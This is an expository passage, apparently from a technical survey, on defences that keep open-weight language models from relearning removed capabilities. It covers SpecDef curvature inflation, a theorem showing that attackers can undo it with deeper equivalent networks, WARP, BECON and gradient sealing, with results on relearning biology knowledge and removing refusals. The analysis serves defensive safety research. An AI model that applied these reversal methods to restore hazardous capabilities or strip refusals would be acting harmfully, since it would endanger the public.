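Rescaling can make an unlearned model relearn faster without changing its outputs, as the query-key experiments showed. Other weight settings compute the same function as the unlearned model but train very badly under ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could release the model with one of those settings to make the removed capability harder to relearn, with no loss of accuracy.

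In a February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues built such a defence by making the loss landscape steeply curved. They also proved that someone who understands the defence can undo it with moderate effort.

### Why steep curvature forces small steps

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If a single weight $w$ has the loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, the curvature is $h$, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta h$ at each update. The weight approaches its best value, zero, only if $\eta$ is below $2/h$. With a larger step, each update overshoots zero by more than the previous error. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for many weights in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. If the loss curves upwards in every direction and its largest curvature is $\sigma_{\max}$, any step size below $2/\sigma_{\max}$ lowers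 the loss.

This limit slows learning in the gentler directions. For example, if two weights have curvatures 10 and 1 and the step size is 0.1, the steep weight reaches zero in one update. The gentle one loses a tenth of its error per update and takes 22 updates to fall below a tenth of its starting value. If the steep curvature is 10,000 instead, a safe step size is about 0.0001, and the gentle weight takes about 23,000 updates.

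Learning slows down only along directions where the loss changes gently. In the two-weight network, raising $b$ made the landscape steeper along the one direction the attacker needed, so relearning got faster until $b$ was large enough to make the steps overshoot.

The standard bound that Rosati and colleagues use for the number of updates grows with distance and with the square root of the curvature, so increasing the curvature 10,000 times multiplies the bound by 100. But this is an upper bound on the updates needed, so training may take fewer. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier work on curvature for treating such a bound as evidence of slow training.

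The practical argument is stronger. Many language models learn nothing when the step size is below about one millionth, because the updates are too small to have any numerical effect. If the landscape is so steep that only step sizes below that are stable, no single step size works.

### From curvature to singular values

A developer can't easily measure the curvature of a language model's loss, because for 8 billion weights the matrix of curvatures has about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Rosati and colleagues use the singular values of the weight matrices instead. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

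A network with three weights in a row shows the connection. If $f(x) = w_3 w_2 w_1 x$, then

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_3\,\partial w_1} = w_2\,x .$$

The middle weight therefore controls part of the curvature for its neighbours. In a larger network, the corresponding block of the curvature matrix $H$ is a product $ABC$. The middle factor $B$ is a weight matrix, and the other two depend on the data and the rest of the network. Writing $\sigma_1$ for the largest singular value and $\sigma_r$ for the $r$-th largest, Rosati and colleagues prove that

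$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; \sigma_{r_1}(A)\;\sigma_1(B)\;\sigma_{r_2}(C)\;\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

for any choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The angles $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ measure how well the directions that the three matrices stretch line up. If they are at right angles, the right-hand side is zero and the bound gives no information. Otherwise, increasing the largest singular value of one weight matrix forces the steepest curvature up.

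### SpecDef

The SpecDef method multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$. It inserts a new layer beside each altered matrix to shrink the same directions by the same factor, so the model's function stays the same. The calculation needs no training and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model.

In most of the experiments, Rosati and colleagues altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They then fine-tuned the model until it passed 60% on the target task or broke down, which they defined as its perplexity doubling. The table compares relearning without SpecDef to relearning under the smallest multiplier they tested that made every run break down at every step size.

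| Model and attack | Fastest relearning without SpecDef | Multiplier at which every run broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B after ELM, biology questions, AdamW | 26 updates | 2,500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers, AdamW | 40 updates | 1,000,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sophia | 36 updates | 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdaHessian | 60 updates | 10,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Muon | 316 updates | 100,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LoRA | 193 updates | 10,000 |

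Sophia and AdaHessian estimate curvature as they train, and Muon adjusts each update to the geometry of the weight matrix. All three failed once the multiplier was large enough, even though an optimiser that allows for curvature might be expected to defeat the defence. With a multiplier of 10,000, the ELM model broke down within 13 updates on average at every step size, and its accuracy on biology ended at about 19–22%. None of the ten earlier defences tested for comparison did as well across step sizes.

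A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, as a larger $b$ did in the two-weight network. At the smallest step size tested on GPT-OSS-20B, the unmodified model needed 580 updates to score above 60%. With a multiplier of 1,000, the average score reached 67% after 16 updates, although at least one run broke down. The number of updates needed to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers similarly fell from 293 to 33.

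A developer therefore has to choose a multiplier for the most resistant combination of task and optimiser, because they can't know which combination an attacker will use. If a training run breaks down, the attacker can also start again from the released weights with different settings. The AdamW runs on Llama-3.1-8B used no step size below one millionth, so their results depend on the assumption that smaller steps don't work.

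SpecDef hardly changed the model's usefulness before fine-tuning. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on four general benchmarks moved by no more than one point. The WMDP score hardly moved either, because SpecDef doesn't remove knowledge. In the relearning test, ELM had removed the knowledge.

The larger drawback is that SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless uses. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues described an earlier version of the method as a global lock on training and compared it to digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on films and music. People often choose open-weight models because they can adapt them, so such a lock gives up much of the benefit of releasing the weights.

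### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues then calculated what it would cost to reverse the defence. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with $n$ layers. For any whole number $k$, they prove that

$$\text{at most } (k-1)\,n \text{ extra layers are enough to reduce } M \text{ to } M^{1/k}$$

without changing the network's function. If $M$ is one million, a network at most three times as deep can bring it down to 100. If the developer squares $M$ to $10^{12}$, the attacker needs a network at most six times as deep to reach the same value. The developer can thus increase the multiplier enormously and add only moderately to the attacker's cost.

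A companion theorem shows that a developer can't avoid this by raising the curvature in some other way. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices can't stretch or bend their inputs without limit. Under these conditions, the only way to make the maximum curvature arbitrarily large without changing the network's function is through the weight matrices, to which the first theorem applies. Both theorems concern feed-forward networks, and extending them to transformers requires further technical assumptions. The attacker must know enough to find the equivalent network and have enough memory to train it.

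The theorem bounds singular values, not relearning times, so Rosati and colleagues tested whether the larger networks could be trained. They applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model trained to refuse harmful requests. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning removed the refusals within ten updates. Reversing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and reversing a multiplier of ten million required one about ten times as large. At the largest size, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases would not stop a well-funded group.

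Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training can't provide security against capable attackers. Their theorems support this for defences that preserve the model's function and work by raising the steepest curvature. The theorems don't cover methods that change what the model computes, although the conclusion is sometimes worded as if they did.

### Why preserving the function removes nothing

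The weakness isn't specific to SpecDef. Suppose a developer applies a symmetry $h$ to an unlearned model $\theta$ and releases $h \cdot \theta$. The relearning time for an attacker who can move freely among equivalent settings is the smallest over all symmetries $g$, and

$$\inf_{g}\;\tau^{\epsilon}(g \cdot h \cdot \theta;\, \mathcal{A}) \;=\; \inf_{g}\;\tau^{\epsilon}(g \cdot \theta;\, \mathcal{A}),$$

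because applying $h$ first and then every possible $g$ reaches exactly the same settings as applying every possible $g$ alone. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues showed that this smallest time is the most that a guarantee covering all equivalent settings can promise. The developer's choice of setting can't raise it.

The developer can influence how much work it takes to get from the released setting to a faster one. A symmetry that took a great deal of work to reverse would give real protection, even though it removed nothing. SpecDef falls short because the limit theorem puts a fairly low upper bound on that work.

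### Hiding forgotten examples

Symmetries have had more success in protecting privacy. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, consider an attacker who has a model from both before and after unlearning. Unlearning usually moves the weights only a little, and the change is approximately

$$\theta_u - \theta_0 \;\approx\; -\eta\,(g_r - c\,g_f),$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient on retained data, $g_f$ is the gradient on the forgotten example, and $c$ sets the strength of the forgetting. By comparing the two models, an attacker can therefore estimate $g_f$, and may be able to tell that the example was in the training data or even reconstruct it. The unlearning meant to protect someone's data can end up exposing it.

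WARP moves the weights before or during unlearning to a place where the model makes nearly the same predictions. It chooses the move $g$ to make

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in F} \lVert \nabla \ell(f(g\cdot\theta,\,x),\,y)\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,\lVert g\cdot\theta - \theta\rVert^2$$

as small as possible while limiting any rise in the retained loss. Here $F$ is the forget set and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The first term shrinks the gradients that would reveal the forgotten examples. The second rewards distance from the starting weights, so that the difference between the two models mixes the effect of unlearning with an unrelated displacement.

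Maheri and colleagues added WARP to six unlearning methods for image classifiers. It reduced the attacker's advantage at recognising forgotten examples by up to 64% when the attacker could see only the model's outputs, and by up to 92% when the attacker had the weights. An exact symmetry applied to a finished model leaves every output unchanged, so it couldn't produce the reduction for attackers who see only outputs. The main version of WARP preserves predictions only on retained data, so it can alter outputs on the forgotten examples. Moving the weights before unlearning can also change the final weights that unlearning produces.

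This success doesn't carry over to capabilities, because the two attackers need different things. The privacy attacker needs information about how one particular set of weights became another, and an unrelated change to the weights can hide it. Someone relearning a capability can ignore the original weights and train the released model. They can also test the result and try again, whereas a privacy attacker often can't check whether a guess was right.

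Smaller gradients offer little protection either, since an attacker can often offset them with a larger step size, as in the two-weight network.

### Defences aimed at chosen data

A defence that steepened the landscape only for hazardous data would leave other fine-tuning possible. A July 2026 paper by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, pursues this approach. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues describe it as work on function-preserving changes to curvature, with guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about the attack. Even when the added curvature is limited to hazardous data, if the change preserves the function, an equivalent parameter setting without that curvature still exists, and a guarantee can hold only against attackers who don't move to it.

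BECON, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, trains the weights against harmful data instead of applying a symmetry. It has two aims. One is to increase the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest for the loss $L_H$ on those data. The other is to put the model on a plateau, where that loss has almost no slope. To find the slope, the method takes one trial step of length $\rho$ downhill. For a small step, the fall in loss is

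$$L_H(\theta) - L_H(\theta_{\text{trial}}) \;\approx\; \rho\,\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert ,$$

and training penalises this fall.

The plateau addresses a weakness in arguments from curvature alone, which is that a steep landscape can still allow rapid progress if the released model sits on a slope. For a loss that curves upwards in every direction, Nguyen and colleagues give a lower bound on the error remaining after a given number of updates, and the bound is higher when the gradients during those updates are small. A certificate needs this kind of bound, but this one requires small gradients throughout the attack, while BECON reduces them only around the released weights. Neural networks also don't satisfy the assumption that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

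Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON models resist relearning better after unlearning and mostly remain useful and trainable. BECON changes the function, so the limit theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but its plateau still depends partly on how the weights represent that function. Rescaling can enlarge a small gradient, but an invertible rescaling can't make a zero gradient nonzero. In the two-neuron network, after both weights of a neuron had been set to zero, resetting an inactive weight produced a nonzero gradient.

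*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to block the gradients inside the network. Many language models contain gates, units that pass their input $u$ through a smooth version of relu called SiLU. The gradient for a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of SiLU at $u$. This slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$, but its size falls to about 0.03 at $u = -5$ and 0.0004 at $u = -10$. Training on hazardous text therefore barely changes the weights of a gate whose input on that text is very negative, much as a relu neuron's weights get no gradient when its input is negative.

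To choose the gates, they briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on sample hazardous data and note which gates' inputs rise. They then train the original model to lower those inputs on the same data, while suppressing hazardous answers and preserving ordinary performance.

An early experiment suggests a limit to this approach. The researchers blocked all updates through the 10% of units in each layer that had changed most in the copy, then trained the model on new facts. The model still learned about three quarters as much as before, so learning can evidently use many other parts of the network.

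The main tests used WMDP and TOFU. On WMDP, the sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% after 125 fine-tuning updates on hazardous biology documents, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected model. But ordinary RMU scored 34.8% after the same attack, so nearly all the protection may come from suppressing the answers. The attack was also fairly mild, since RMU failed much sooner when Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions from the test.

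On TOFU, Li and colleagues wanted to stop models from learning about authors the models had never seen. They measured how much of the text each model could reproduce, called its extraction score, and recorded the highest score it reached while keeping at least 90% of its usefulness. The defender and attacker used different questions about the same authors.

| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing |
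|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 98.4% |

Sealing helped the smaller Llama models a good deal and had almost no effect on the largest Qwen model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker extracted more from the sealed model than from the unprotected one. The extraction score can rise if a model stays useful for longer during the attack, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean the sealed model learned faster. After five passes through the attack data, the sealed model scored slightly lower than the unprotected one (18.0% compared with 19.6%).

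The seal was only partial. In Qwen3.5-2B, the average slope in the selected gates fell by about 23% on the attacker's data. Li and colleagues also say that their results don't show slower learning throughout an attack, since the sealed model started with a lower score and the gap narrowed.

Gradient sealing changes the function, so it too falls outside the limit theorem. It could therefore remove something that no symmetry could restore, but this isn't guaranteed, because someone who holds the weights can also change the gates. The theory behind gradient sealing bounds how much the model can learn from one small update, and a lower bound on relearning time would need a similar bound for every update. The experiments used only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, with one step size for each model.

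### Accidents and determined attackers

Slowing relearning helps most against "negligent" use, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists alongside malicious use. Someone adapting a model for customer service, for example, has no reason to search for an equivalent network. Rosati and colleagues recommend their method only for such settings. They expect higher training costs to do little against a state weapons programme. They suggest looking instead at measures that could restrict what people can do with the weights, such as encryption or hardware that checks what software is running.

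Accidental relearning has its own connection with curvature. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines why further training on general text so easily reverses fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. If $L$ is the loss on the narrow examples and an update changes the weights by $\delta$, then

$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \nabla L \cdot \delta \;+\; \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta .$$

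At the end of fine-tuning, the first term may be close to zero, but the second can still be large in a steep landscape. In Pythia-70M, the second term became more important as the share of narrow examples in the fine-tuning data grew. A removal trained mainly on a forget set may be fragile for the same reason. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data is a known remedy and may protect a removal from accidental damage without making the model harder to adapt.

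A defence against accidents also has to let ordinary users train the model, or they will have a reason to remove the defence. SpecDef fails this requirement because it blocks all training. Gradient sealing did better, with three sealed models reaching losses within 0.005 of the unprotected models' losses after two passes of fine-tuning on economics.
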